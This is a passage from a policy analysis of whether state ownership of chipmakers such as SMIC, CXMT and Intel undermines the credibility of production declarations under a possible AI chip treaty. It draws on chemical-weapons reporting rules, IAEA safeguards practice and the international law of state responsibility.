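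TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) reports that six large state banks also joined as investors, but no bank appears among SMIC South's owners. The banks' money probably reached SMIC South through Big Fund III, in which state banks are shareholders. If so, state banks indirectly own part of the plant, apart from any loans they may have made.

Under the previous agreement, the public funds held a majority of SMIC South's equity but not of its board seats. SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020) explains how SMIC kept control when its share of SMIC South fell from 50.1 to 38.5 percent. SMIC could appoint four of the seven directors and nominate the chairman, and it ran the plant day to day. Big Fund I, Big Fund II and the first Shanghai fund appointed one director each.

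Any one fund could also block certain decisions, because all seven directors had to agree before SMIC South could amend its articles, change its registered capital or take on new investors. The two phases of the Big Fund jointly chose the chair of the supervisory board, which oversaw the directors and could review the company's finances.

None of these rights let a fund change a wafer count. SMIC's employees kept the production records, and the funds' clearest powers concerned money and ownership. But the funds could see much of what happened at the company, and Huang, the Big Fund vice president on SMIC's board, is also a director of SMIC South. A government with that much access could use it to check the managers' figures or to make sure everyone reported the same false figures.

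Control of SMIC South depends mostly on who controls SMIC. It seems fairly likely that the state could get false figures from the plant if it put serious pressure on SMIC's leadership. It is much less clear that this would be as simple as giving an order to a government department, because most of SMIC's shares and five of its nine board seats are outside the state shareholders' direct control.

### CXMT

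In a draft prospectus, the memory maker CXMT (2025) reported that its largest shareholder before its stock market listing was Qinghui Jidian, with 21.67 percent, and that the company had no controlling shareholder.

That statement can be true of a company with heavy state ownership. Suppose five public bodies each owned 12 percent of a company. Together they would own 60 percent, but none would control it alone, and the company could accurately report that it had no controlling shareholder unless the five had agreed to act together. Such owners may have trouble agreeing, though, especially if some answer to Beijing and others to a city or province.

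Qinghui Jidian is a limited partnership in Hefei, so its 21.67 percent stake in CXMT raises the same difficulty as the Beijing partnership's stake in SMIC. The stake can't be classified as public or private until it is clear which partner decides how the partnership votes and whose money is in it. A city might supply nearly all the capital but leave the votes to a private manager, which would make the stake public property under private control. CXMT's total public stake also depends on tracing its other large shareholders in the same way.

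China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) reported that CXMT planned to issue 6.69 billion new shares in its July 2026 listing, about 10 percent of the enlarged total. The existing shareholders weren't selling, so each kept about nine-tenths of its previous percentage. Qinghui Jidian's stake fell from 21.67 to about 19.5 percent, or to about 19.2 percent if the underwriter used its full option to issue 15 percent more shares.

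The same arithmetic applies to any combined public stake. If *p* is the public percentage before the listing and *n* is the percentage of the enlarged company that public bodies bought in it, then the public percentage afterward is

0.9*p* + *n*.

Public bodies that owned at least 55.6 percent before the listing would still have a majority after it, even if they bought no shares in it. The listing could therefore have ended a narrow public majority, but it couldn't have made a heavily state-owned company mostly private.

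Some of the new shareholders are also customers or suppliers. Xiaomi, Alibaba Cloud and ZTE agreed to buy shares, as did several makers of chip equipment and materials. These companies may care about honest accounts, since they have money at stake and know the industry. But they and all the other buyers together get only 10 percent of CXMT, so they are unlikely to have much say in what it reports to a government.

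CXMT has probably depended more on outside money than SMIC has. It made a net loss every year from 2022 to 2024 and again in the first half of 2025. In the middle of 2025, it had liabilities of about $23 billion and assets of $40 billion. The investors and lenders who financed it through those losses had influence over it, but that influence has presumably weakened since then, because its listing was due to raise 57.9 billion yuan and demand for AI has increased memory sales.

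### The Huawei-linked fabs

Press reports have linked two Shenzhen chipmakers, SwaySure and Pengxinwei, to both Huawei and public investors from the city. The two claims need different evidence. A company registry can show who owns the shares, but ties to Huawei depend more on who designed the production line, where the engineers used to work, who orders the equipment and who takes the finished chips, none of which a registry shows.

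Neither company is listed on a stock market, so there is no equivalent of SMIC's interim report to show who owns them. Reports of Huawei's role mostly describe cooperation, which falls well short of proof that Huawei chooses the managers. The evidence is good enough to put both companies on a list of sites that an inspectorate should ask about, but not to say what percentage the state owns or who would decide what they report.

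If both claims are true, these fabs could reverse the usual worry about state ownership. Huawei says that its employees own it through a trade union body, so a fab that belonged to Shenzhen on paper but took its instructions from Huawei would have a public owner and a more or less private operator. The city might then know less about the plant's output than Huawei did, and could pass on a false figure from the company without noticing. But Huawei and the government may want the same false figure, and then the division between them would offer little protection.

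| Firm | Public stake | Evidence of state control | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | At least 23.3% of all shares in June 2026 | Four of nine directors come from two public shareholders, but no disclosed owner has more than 13.5% | High on the minimum stake, moderate on control |
| SMIC North | No direct stake since June 2026; about 23% through SMIC | SMIC owns all of it | High on the stake, moderate on control |
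| SMIC South | 51.8% directly, or 58.4% if all the funds are public | Under the 2020 agreement, funds could block major changes, but SMIC appointed most directors and ran the plant | Fairly high on the stake, moderate on control |
| CXMT | Total uncertain; the largest holder had 21.67% before the listing and about 19.5% after | No controlling shareholder; the role of the Hefei partnership is unclear | Low |
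| SwaySure and Pengxinwei | Uncertain | Reported backing from Shenzhen and reported ties to Huawei | Low |

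## How mandatory reporting by private firms works

The argument from ownership compares state-owned chipmakers with private firms that must report by law, so it depends on how well that private reporting works. The closest working model is the chemical industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, private plants report their output to a government office. The government then includes the figures in its declarations to an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

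The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons but lets its members make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. It lists the chemicals subject to the closest monitoring in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons, while industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. AI chips resemble phosgene more than nerve gas, because a treaty would have to monitor ordinary factories that make a legal product.

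Two articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, set up the reporting. Article VI requires every member state to declare the relevant chemicals and facilities on its territory each year, whoever owns them, and to give inspectors access. Article VII requires each member to pass criminal laws that ban people and companies from doing what the treaty bans states from doing, and to name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW.

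In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, and the Commerce Department regulates the companies through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), first issued in 1999.

### The duty and the signature

Suppose an American company made 5,000 tonnes of phosgene at its only plant in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 714* requires a declaration from any site where a single plant made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical the previous year. The company's declaration would be due on February 28, 2027, according to *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 3 Declarations, Reports, and Amendments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. By September 3 each year, the company must also declare what it expects to make the following year.

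A company that makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene only has to declare that its output was between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, so it could almost double its production and still declare the same range. This may be precise enough for phosgene, since the treaty doesn't limit how much of it industry makes, but it would be far too vague for AI chips. If a fab truthfully declared between 1,000 and 10,000 wafer starts a month, a treaty partner couldn't tell whether the fab had made enough chips for one large data center or for ten.

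The 30-tonne threshold also leaves a gap because it applies to each plant separately. A site with three plants that each make 29 tonnes declares none of its 87 tonnes. A chip treaty with a similar threshold would give companies a reason to split production between small lines.

A named person is responsible for the declaration. The owner, the operator or a senior manager must sign the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Schedule 3 Declaration or Report Certification Form* (2004), certifying that the information is "true and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. The certification covers omissions as well as wrong numbers, but the qualification about knowledge probably protects a manager whose staff gave them false figures.

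Companies that file online make the same certification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Web-DESI Certification Letter* requires a company officer to confirm that they have the power to bind the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 711* requires reported numbers to be as precise as existing documents, equipment and measurement techniques reasonably allow, within the rounding rules for each type of chemical. This standard would be demanding for fabs if they could not report in wide ranges. Chipmakers test individual dies to find the ones that work, so a company could hardly claim to have only a rough idea of its yield.

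### Records and inspections

The invented company must keep the documents behind its declaration for five years, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 721*. Because its site is large enough for OPCW inspections, it must also keep records of the chemicals and raw materials that move into, around and out of the plant. If it stores its records as digital images, the system must log every change, who made it and when. Once an agency has asked for a record, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission.

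Raw-material records probably do more to discourage false figures than the declaration does. Manufacturers make phosgene from carbon monoxide and chlorine, and each tonne of phosgene contains about 0.72 tonnes of chlorine. If a company made 5,000 tonnes but declared 1,000, about 2,900 tonnes of chlorine would be unaccounted for. The company would also have to falsify its purchase records, and its chlorine supplier would still have the real ones. Records of blank wafers and process chemicals could provide the same check on a fab, though they would give a much better estimate of wafer starts than of yield.

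American officials can ask any company covered by the rules for information, and it has 30 working days to reply. The OPCW can also inspect sites that make more than 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. It picks sites partly at random, under limits set out in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's detailed rules, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. No site can receive more than two of these inspections a year. Each country also has a combined annual cap for Schedule 3 sites and plants that make many other organic chemicals. The cap is three visits plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower.

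A country with 1,000 declared sites would therefore receive at most 20 visits a year. If each site were equally likely to be chosen, it would be visited once every 50 years on average, and the chance of a visit during the five years that a company keeps its records would be about 10 percent. Inspections under an AI treaty could be much more frequent, since few countries have more than a handful of advanced fabs and inspectors could visit all of them every year.

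The OPCW gives the United States at least 120 hours' notice before it arrives at a Schedule 3 plant. The National Authority then notifies the plant in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, according to the eCFR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*, the bureau seeks a warrant if the plant doesn't consent within four hours of receiving the bureau's notice. A company therefore has nearly five days to prepare, which may be long enough to edit a production database, though not to dismantle a fab.

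The inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration, but they particularly aim to confirm that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, which is much easier than auditing a year's output. The treaty lets inspectors see records only when they and the host government agree that it would help, but the American rules require the company to provide the documents behind its declaration.

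The US government still acts as an intermediary between the inspectors and the company. Its officials escort the inspectors, pass the company's documents to them, and decide whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable. This is a sensible way to protect the company from excessive demands, but it would give a government that wanted to hide something several chances to obstruct the inspection.

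### Penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719* still gives the original maximum fines, which are $25,000 for obstructing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to keep records or submit required information. Inflation adjustments have nearly doubled both. The current amounts are in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, which also lists fines under related laws:

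| Violation | Maximum civil fine per violation |
|---|---|
| Obstructing an inspection under the chemical weapons law | $48,119, with each day counted separately |
| Failing to keep records, submit information or give access to records under the same law | $9,624 |
| Violating the law that applies the Additional Protocol, an agreement on nuclear inspections | $39,106 |
| Violating the 2018 export-control law | $374,474, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater |

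These 2025 figures still apply. The White House budget office (OMB) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data for this year's increase.

The fine for a missing report is tiny for a chemical company and would be almost irrelevant to a chipmaker. If an AI chip sold for $20,000, an invented but plausible price, the maximum fine would be less than half of that. If a company faced a 2 percent chance of detection each year, the expected fine would be about $190. The fine for obstructing inspectors is larger because it grows every day. A company that kept them out for 30 days could owe $1.4 million, which a large company could also afford.

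Anyone who knowingly breaks the rules on records, reports or inspections can go to prison for up to a year. This probably deters the people who sign more than a fine does, because a company can treat a small fine as a business expense, but its managers would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

Part 719 penalizes people who willfully fail or refuse to submit required information, but it doesn't list a false declaration as a separate violation. A prosecutor might argue that knowingly submitting a false figure counts as failing to submit the required one, and general laws against lying to the federal government could also apply. National laws implementing a chip treaty should explicitly prohibit false figures, because misreporting is the main thing they would need to deter.

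No single official can impose the civil fines. The Commerce Department investigates and recommends a case, the State Department issues the formal notice, and the company can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. This protects companies from arbitrary punishment and makes it somewhat harder for a government to use an invented violation to threaten a company that refuses to falsify its figures.

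### From a company's figure to a national declaration

Under the treaty, annual declarations of past production are due within 90 days of the end of the year. The US government therefore has about a month after the companies' deadline to compile and send them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each plant's production declaration goes to the OPCW under the plant's own name and also counts toward the national total where one is required. Import and export reports count only toward national totals, broken down by country, so the OPCW doesn't see which company traded what.

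A government can alter a national total without changing any company's records, but it would need the company's help to hide a change to a fab's declaration. A chip treaty should therefore require figures for each fab, even if it limits only national output.

Trade totals have a different safeguard, which is that both trading partners declare them. If the United States declares that it exported 500 tonnes of phosgene to another member, that country should declare 500 tonnes of imports from the United States. Honest figures may differ because of timing or rounding, but a large, persistent gap would be suspicious. The same comparison would work for imported and exported AI chips, but not for chips that a country makes and uses at home, because no foreign partner has a matching record.

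Other members can also ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 3 sites. The list includes each site's location, its owner or operator, and the chemicals it makes, but not the amounts. A rival government can compare the list with its own intelligence to look for missing plants.

### Why a treaty partner might believe the figures

The company and the government usually have different motives to lie, which is a better reason to believe a private company's figures than fines and inspections. Fines are too small and inspections too rare to be the main reason. A company might understate output to avoid an inspection or hide an illegal sale, while a government might do it to hide a weapons program. The government has good reason to expose the company's lie, and the company gains little from the government's lie unless someone pays or threatens it.

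To hide 4,000 tonnes of the invented company's phosgene, the US government would need a manager willing to sign a false statement, employees willing to change the purchase records, and probably a supplier willing to keep quiet. The company would then know a secret that could badly damage the government, and could use it to demand favors. A careful government might well decide to build its own secret plant instead. Private reporting would then help keep the declared figures accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the undeclared plant.

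Hidden output also leaves a financial trail. If the company records its revenue from the secret phosgene, its accounts won't match its declaration. If it doesn't, it has to deceive its auditors, the tax authorities and its shareholders, who could sue if they found out. This trail would probably be even more useful for AI chips, which are worth far more. But this safeguard depends on outside investors and honest auditors, not on private ownership as such, so a listed company with large state shareholders, such as SMIC, may have some of it too.

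A regulator can also threaten to stop a firm from operating. *Details of International Material Control and Accounting* (Sanders, 1981) describes how private nuclear plants in the United States reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which passed the information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The commission could suspend or revoke the license of a plant that broke the reporting rules. A plant that can't operate loses all its revenue, so losing its license is a much more serious threat than a $9,624 fine.

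The nuclear system also gave the regulator independent knowledge of the plants. Operators had to measure their nuclear material, estimate how uncertain those measurements were, and investigate any difference between what one plant shipped and another received. They had to tell the commission promptly if the accounts suggested a loss or an unauthorized removal. The commission's inspectors also checked the plants, both before the IAEA did and alongside it. A fab license with similar conditions would make private reports more credible than the chemical rules do, provided the government was willing to close a valuable fab.

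### Where private reporting falls short

Companies worry that production data will reveal their costs or customers to competitors. American law exempts confidential business information collected for the Chemical Weapons Convention from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and competitors can't get it that way. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, does allow the government to share the information with the OPCW, other treaty members and committees of Congress. Yield data would be at least as sensitive for chipmakers. If a treaty kept yields secret, many of the people best placed to notice false figures wouldn't see them.

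Regulators also depend heavily on the industry they regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips as well as the chemical rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says the bureau's small budget and outdated technology make enforcement difficult. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to fully solve the problem. They conclude that the most practical ways to check where chips go rely on private companies working with the government. Those companies could include independent auditors accredited by the bureau, though no accreditation system exists yet.

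Export licenses and filings show the bureau how many chips a company has shipped over time, but not how many are at a given site today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building may have no reliable number to compare with the count. One group of approved data centers does have to keep these logs and report twice a year, which gives the bureau a model it could extend.

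A private company's staff can also deceive a government on their own initiative. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

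These are allegations, and they concern where chips went rather than how many a fab made. But they are a good reason not to treat private ownership as evidence of honesty. If they are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have confirmed a false inventory. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the identities of their guides. Both precautions would be equally useful at a state-owned site.

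Private reporting is weakest when the company and the government want to hide the same thing. A defense contractor may have a strong commercial reason to keep its best customer's secrets, and the government that should punish it for a false declaration may have requested that declaration. Having private shareholders doesn't make the company's interests differ from the government's in that case, and some shareholders may profit from the secret contract.

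The American systems also treat the government's own activities separately. The Commerce Department's chemical rules let the OPCW make a challenge inspection, a visit prompted by suspicion, at private sites that have never filed a declaration. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security excludes US government facilities from these rules, although the treaty still applies to them.

Sanders described a similar nuclear arrangement. The United States, which already had nuclear weapons, kept activities of direct national security significance off the list of places that the IAEA could inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw reporting by private plants, and the Department of Energy did the same for facilities run by its own contractors. Those contractors could be private companies, but the department that hired them also supervised their reporting.

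## Separating the plant operator from the national authority

The second premise of the argument from ownership is that a state that controls its chipmakers can make their records agree with its declaration. This is easiest when the people who run a fab also keep the national accounts of its output, and harder when those accounts are kept by a separate office that employs its own inspectors and gains nothing from the fab's success. Nuclear inspectors call this separation functional independence, and the IAEA has had to take it into account since the 1970s.

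### The rule in the nuclear agreements

INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements with countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country runs a national system to account for its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the results with its own measurements. The template caps the amount of routine inspection at each type of plant. Within that cap, the IAEA uses five criteria in paragraph 81 to decide how often and how closely to inspect.

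Under criterion (b), the effectiveness of the national system, the IAEA considers how far plant operators are "functionally independent of the State's accounting and control system". It also considers whether the country has the required measurement and record-keeping procedures, how promptly it reports, how well its reports match the IAEA's own findings, and how much material is unaccounted for. Functional independence is one of five considerations within one of five criteria, so a country with weak separation but prompt, accurate reports could still do fairly well.

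Paragraph 81(b) concerns the division of duties and doesn't mention who owns the plant. A state-owned electricity company can meet the standard if a separate office keeps and checks the national accounts, but a private company would fail if the government paid it to keep the national accounts for its own reactor.

If the national authority is only weakly separated from the plant operator, the IAEA may inspect more, but it doesn't reject the country's declaration. Paragraph 81(b) is therefore a reasonable precedent for relying less on a national system that operators run themselves, but it gives little support for counting public ownership against a declaration. It also assumes an inspectorate that can visit more often, and a treaty partner without one can only adjust how much it trusts the declaration.

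### What the IAEA's guidance adds

The IAEA addressed state-run plants in a mid-1970s article, *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*. In a number of its member countries, only the state could engage in nuclear activities. The IAEA advised states that operate their own plants to clearly separate responsibility for running the plant from responsibility for the accounts. It neither advised these states to privatize nor treated their accounts as worthless.

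The article also distinguishes two levels of national checking. At the lower level, the authority checks that operators can account for their material. At the higher level, it continually verifies that they have done so. For a fab, this is roughly the difference between approving SMIC's procedure for counting wafers and sending officials to count them. The IAEA was willing to relax some of its checks in countries that reached the higher level. It would still take independent measurements, however, and could not transfer its responsibility to the country.

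The IAEA's later *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls for more separation than paragraph 81(b) does. Under the handbook, the national authority must be visibly separate from whoever promotes the nuclear industry, and the IAEA will consider this when it plans inspections. A ministry that operates no plants can still fail this test. If its minister's success depends on the industry's growth, its officials have a reason to overlook awkward figures. The handbook also assigns a plant's accounts to staff who have no part in running the plant.

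The IAEA's non-binding *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) gives the example of an authority that moved from a trade and energy ministry to an environment ministry because the trade ministry was too close to the nuclear industry. According to the guide, countries with nuclear plants might place the authority as high as the prime minister's office or parliament, and its independence also depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, how it settles disputes, and whether it has enough money and expertise.

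Expertise may be the hardest of these to supply. In the five countries surveyed in the IAEA guide, the national authorities each had two to five operational staff for safeguards. In the country with the largest inventory, five people spent about 60 percent of their time on safeguards, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. They covered eight facilities or accounting areas and more than 21,000 batches of nuclear material. Three officials at a chip authority, even if independent, would probably have to accept most of what a fab's operator told them about its yield.

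A more basic limit of functional independence is that it mainly protects the state from the operator. Experts convened by the IAEA in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that a national accounting system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state's jurisdiction, a list that doesn't include the state itself. The handbook compares national checks to a bank's internal audit and the IAEA's checks to an external one. Internal auditors can catch a dishonest branch manager, but they are much less useful if the bank's owners ordered the fraud.

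Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty partner sees a 20 percent chance that a country's declaration is false. Half of that is the risk that a company hides output from its government, and half is the risk that the government orders the false figure. Suppose also that an independent national authority catches four in five of the companies' false figures and none of the government's. Out of 100 such declarations, the authority would pass 80 honest ones, 2 falsified by companies and 10 falsified on government orders. The chance that a declaration it passes is false would therefore be 13 percent, down from 20 percent. Even if the authority caught every false figure from a company, the chance would still be 11 percent.

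A treaty partner should therefore care a lot about functional independence if it mostly worries about SMIC deceiving Beijing, but much less if it mostly worries about Beijing deceiving it. In the second case, a separate office only adds a few officials who would have to keep the secret.

### Who would do what in China

China has no office for chip declarations, since no treaty requires one. Ownership records and the general duties of Chinese ministries show who owns, funds, promotes and regulates the chipmakers, but we can only infer who would collect and sign the figures.

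| Role | Bodies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The finance ministry, through the Big Fund; the state assets commission, which supervises central state-owned groups such as CICT; local governments, through their own funds | Ownership records and official duties |
| Funder | The Big Fund, state banks and local funds | Ownership records |
| Promoter | The industry ministry, the national planning agency and local governments | Official duties |
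| Regulator | The planning agency for large projects, the industry ministry for the sector and the Commerce Ministry for export controls | Official duties |
| National authority | Probably the industry ministry | Inference from its role under the chemical weapons treaty |
| Declarant | The central government, probably through the foreign or commerce ministry | Inference from diplomatic practice |

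China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is the most likely national authority because it already houses the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also knows the chip industry well. But one of its main jobs is to help that industry grow, so choosing it would not meet the handbook's advice to separate the national authority from the body that promotes the industry.

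China might do better on the narrower test in paragraph 81(b). The ministry's officials don't run SMIC's fabs, and SMIC's employees wouldn't keep the national accounts. If the ministry had competent inspectors who counted wafers themselves, a nuclear inspector could fairly call SMIC functionally independent of the accounting system, at least on paper, even though public bodies own much of the company.

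The ministries and the state assets commission all answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, and ultimately to the Communist Party's leadership. Someone at that level could tell the owner what the fab should report and tell the national authority to accept it. This is the best argument for the second premise, but it is not enough on its own, because it would apply to nearly every government whose ministries share a superior. The American departments of State and Commerce, for example, both answer to the president.

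A declaration is more credible if someone outside the chain of command over the plant and the national authority can refuse to cooperate or expose a false figure. Such a check is probably weaker in China than in the United States, because China's courts and legislature are also under Party leadership. If so, the main weakness of China's declarations comes from its wider political system, and a private Chinese fab's declarations would have the same weakness.

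Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, raise the same problem for Chinese AI companies. They ask how regulators can ensure that companies meet their obligations "if both of them are owned by the state". They think nobody can answer this without clearly separating regulation from technology development. That seems too strong, because the IAEA has long inspected state-run plants, and an outside inspector can find some of the answers. Wu and Liu also offer no evidence on how Chinese regulators treat state-owned companies, so they don't show how large the risk is.

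China could improve the arrangement fairly easily by moving the chip accounts to its statistics bureau, which already publishes national chip output and isn't responsible for the industry's growth. This would separate counting from promotion, much as the move to an environment ministry did in the IAEA's example. It would help most against false reporting by companies and ambitious industrial officials, but very little if the State Council ordered the accounts falsified.

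### When a company's act is the state's act

Suppose SMIC gives the national authority a false wafer count. Under international law, whether China itself has done something wrong depends much less on who owns SMIC than one might expect.

The term "state-owned enterprise" is loose. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a definition from the UN's trade and development body that covers commercial companies in which a government has a controlling interest, including a "significant minority" stake. Under that definition, SMIC would probably count as state-owned, and Intel might too.

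The main rules on responsibility come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which completed its articles on the subject in 2001. Three of them matter most here:

- Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. This covers ministries, courts and local governments.
- Under Article 5, the same is true of a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when it is using that authority.
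- Under Article 8, it is true of anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Under Article 5, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest someone, but not when its clerks sell tickets. Making chips is more like selling tickets. If Chinese law gave SMIC the job of certifying other companies' output for the treaty, its certificates might well count as acts of the state, but its own chip production would not.

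Under Article 5, the size of the state's shareholding does not determine whether a company's conduct is attributed to the state. Under Article 8, the commission starts from the principle that a company is legally separate from its owners, even when the owner is a state. It cites a case in which Iran's state-owned oil company took property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, tribunals held the state responsible because it had used its ownership or control specifically to get a particular result.

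The standard of proof can be high. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the conduct of the contras, a rebel force it had helped to finance and supply. The court required effective control over the operations in which the alleged violations took place. Even heavy dependence on American support was not enough to attribute all the rebels' conduct to the United States.

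If SMIC's managers understate output to avoid attention, that is probably not an act of the Chinese state, but it is if a ministry tells them to do it. The same is true if the ministry instructs a private company, since Article 8 applies to private and state-owned companies alike. Ownership matters mainly because it gives the state one way to issue the instruction, and it is a reason to look for evidence that the state did so.

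The declaration is a separate act, submitted by a ministry. A ministry is a state organ under Article 4, so the false national figure is China's act even if the lie began at SMIC. Whether China has broken the treaty depends on what it promised. It would be liable for SMIC's lie if it promised to declare accurate figures, but might not be if it promised only to take reasonable care. A chip treaty should require accuracy, because otherwise a government could blame a company it partly owns for every false figure.

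These rules are a poor guide to credibility, though, because they assign responsibility after the facts are known, and a treaty partner has to decide what to believe before then. The partner will rarely have proof of a secret instruction, but it can reasonably doubt SMIC's figures even if no tribunal would hold China responsible for SMIC's conduct.

### Public stakes outside China

The United States would also have trouble meeting a strict test of functional independence. Its government owns part of Intel, the largest American company that both designs and makes advanced processors. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan 2026) reports that Intel gave the government a 10 percent stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won. Court documents suggest that Intel had little choice, since the Commerce Department told it the deal was not a negotiation. A judge is due to hear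 the case on December 10.

The government's 433.3 million Intel shares were worth about $24 billion in early November, down from $61 billion in June, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). Its percentage stake has also fallen. *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (Semafor, 2026) put the stake at 9.9 percent in August, just before a sale of up to $20 billion in new shares that the government did not join.

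The US government has few formal powers at Intel. It has no board seat, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B after CHIPS Act grants*. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share only if Intel sells majority control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Chinese state shareholders supply four of SMIC's nine directors, which gives them much better access to that company.

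But the government's influence extends beyond its formal powers. Semafor reports that Intel's chief executive called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing the share sale, and that Lutnick approved of it. Lutnick's department obtained the stake and also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects the chemical declarations. If a chip treaty copied the chemical one, Intel would report its output to the department that negotiated for its shares.

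By the handbook's test, that is arguably worse than China's arrangement, which spreads ownership and promotion over several ministries. The State Department would provide some separation if it were the national authority, as it is for chemicals. Intel's other shareholders still own about nine-tenths of the company. The evidence of the Commerce Department's pressure also came out in court, which seems the most important of these points for credibility. The pressure began when Intel was entirely private, so a private chipmaker may not be able to refuse its government either.

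A government's financial interest may also conflict with its interest under a treaty. As an owner with a paper loss of $37 billion, it might welcome news of rising output, but it would prefer a low figure if the country were close to its production limit.

Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and still has a single-digit percentage of its shares and a representative on its board. Its stake is smaller than the US government's in Intel, but the board seat gives it better access to internal information. These ties are little reason to discount TSMC's figures heavily, since foreign investors own most of the company and its largest customers are abroad. Those customers' order and delivery records can be used to check TSMC's output, and neither TSMC nor Taiwan controls them.

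Ownership percentages are less useful for judging GlobalFoundries. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, holds a large majority of it, so it is far more state-owned than SMIC's parent company. But GlobalFoundries' main fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which would declare their output, and Abu Dhabi could not easily make those countries' national authorities accept a false figure. The second premise therefore doesn't hold here, because the state that owns the company is not the one declaring its output. GlobalFoundries also stopped developing seven-nanometer chips in 2018, so its output would matter little to a count of advanced AI chips.

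Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that plans to mass-produce two-nanometer chips from 2027, is closer to the Chinese case. Japan's government is a shareholder and the company's main source of money. The industry ministry promotes the project and administers export controls, so it might also end up collecting the production figures. If a treaty partner trusts SMIC's declarations less because the same government owns the company, promotes it and counts its chips, it should also trust Rapidus's declarations less. The partner could still trust Rapidus more than SMIC if it thinks Japanese courts, journalists and opposition parties are more likely to expose a false figure.

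### Whether the state is one actor

A state is a single actor for purposes of legal responsibility, so under Article 4 it is responsible for the acts of its regions and cities even when its constitution gives the central government no power over them. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in a death-penalty case, telling the United States that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international obligations. China would likewise be responsible for a false report by a district government.

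The assumption is much less useful for predicting what a declaration will contain. Local governments in China compete for chip projects because a fab brings investment, jobs and prestige, and local officials can advance their careers by attracting one. They therefore have reasons to exaggerate capacity, while a central government under a production limit has reasons to understate it. If the national authority relied on local offices for its figures, it could receive inflated numbers that Beijing didn't want.

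Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) shows how wrong such numbers can be. It began in 2017 in a district of Wuhan, in central China, with plans for 14- and seven-nanometer chips and an announced budget of more than 100 billion yuan. The district's investment company held a minority stake, and a little-known private company from Beijing held the rest. The private owner never paid in the capital it had promised, according to press accounts, which are the source of most public information about the project.

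HSMC still looked convincing at first. It hired a former senior TSMC executive to run the company and celebrated the arrival of an advanced ASML lithography machine. It then reportedly pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. In mid-2020, the district government warned in a report on local investment that the project could stop for lack of money. The district later took over the company, which closed in 2021 without making chips commercially.

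The private promoters appear to have deceived the district about their money and their ability to build a fab. The district probably made this easier. It had put public money and its reputation into the project, so its officials had little reason to ask hard questions, and its support made HSMC more believable to contractors, recruits and higher levels of government. Some officials may have known more than they admitted, but press accounts don't establish this. There is no good evidence that Beijing invented the fab to mislead foreigners. Its planning agency responded in October 2020 by warning local governments that they would be held responsible for the chip projects they backed.

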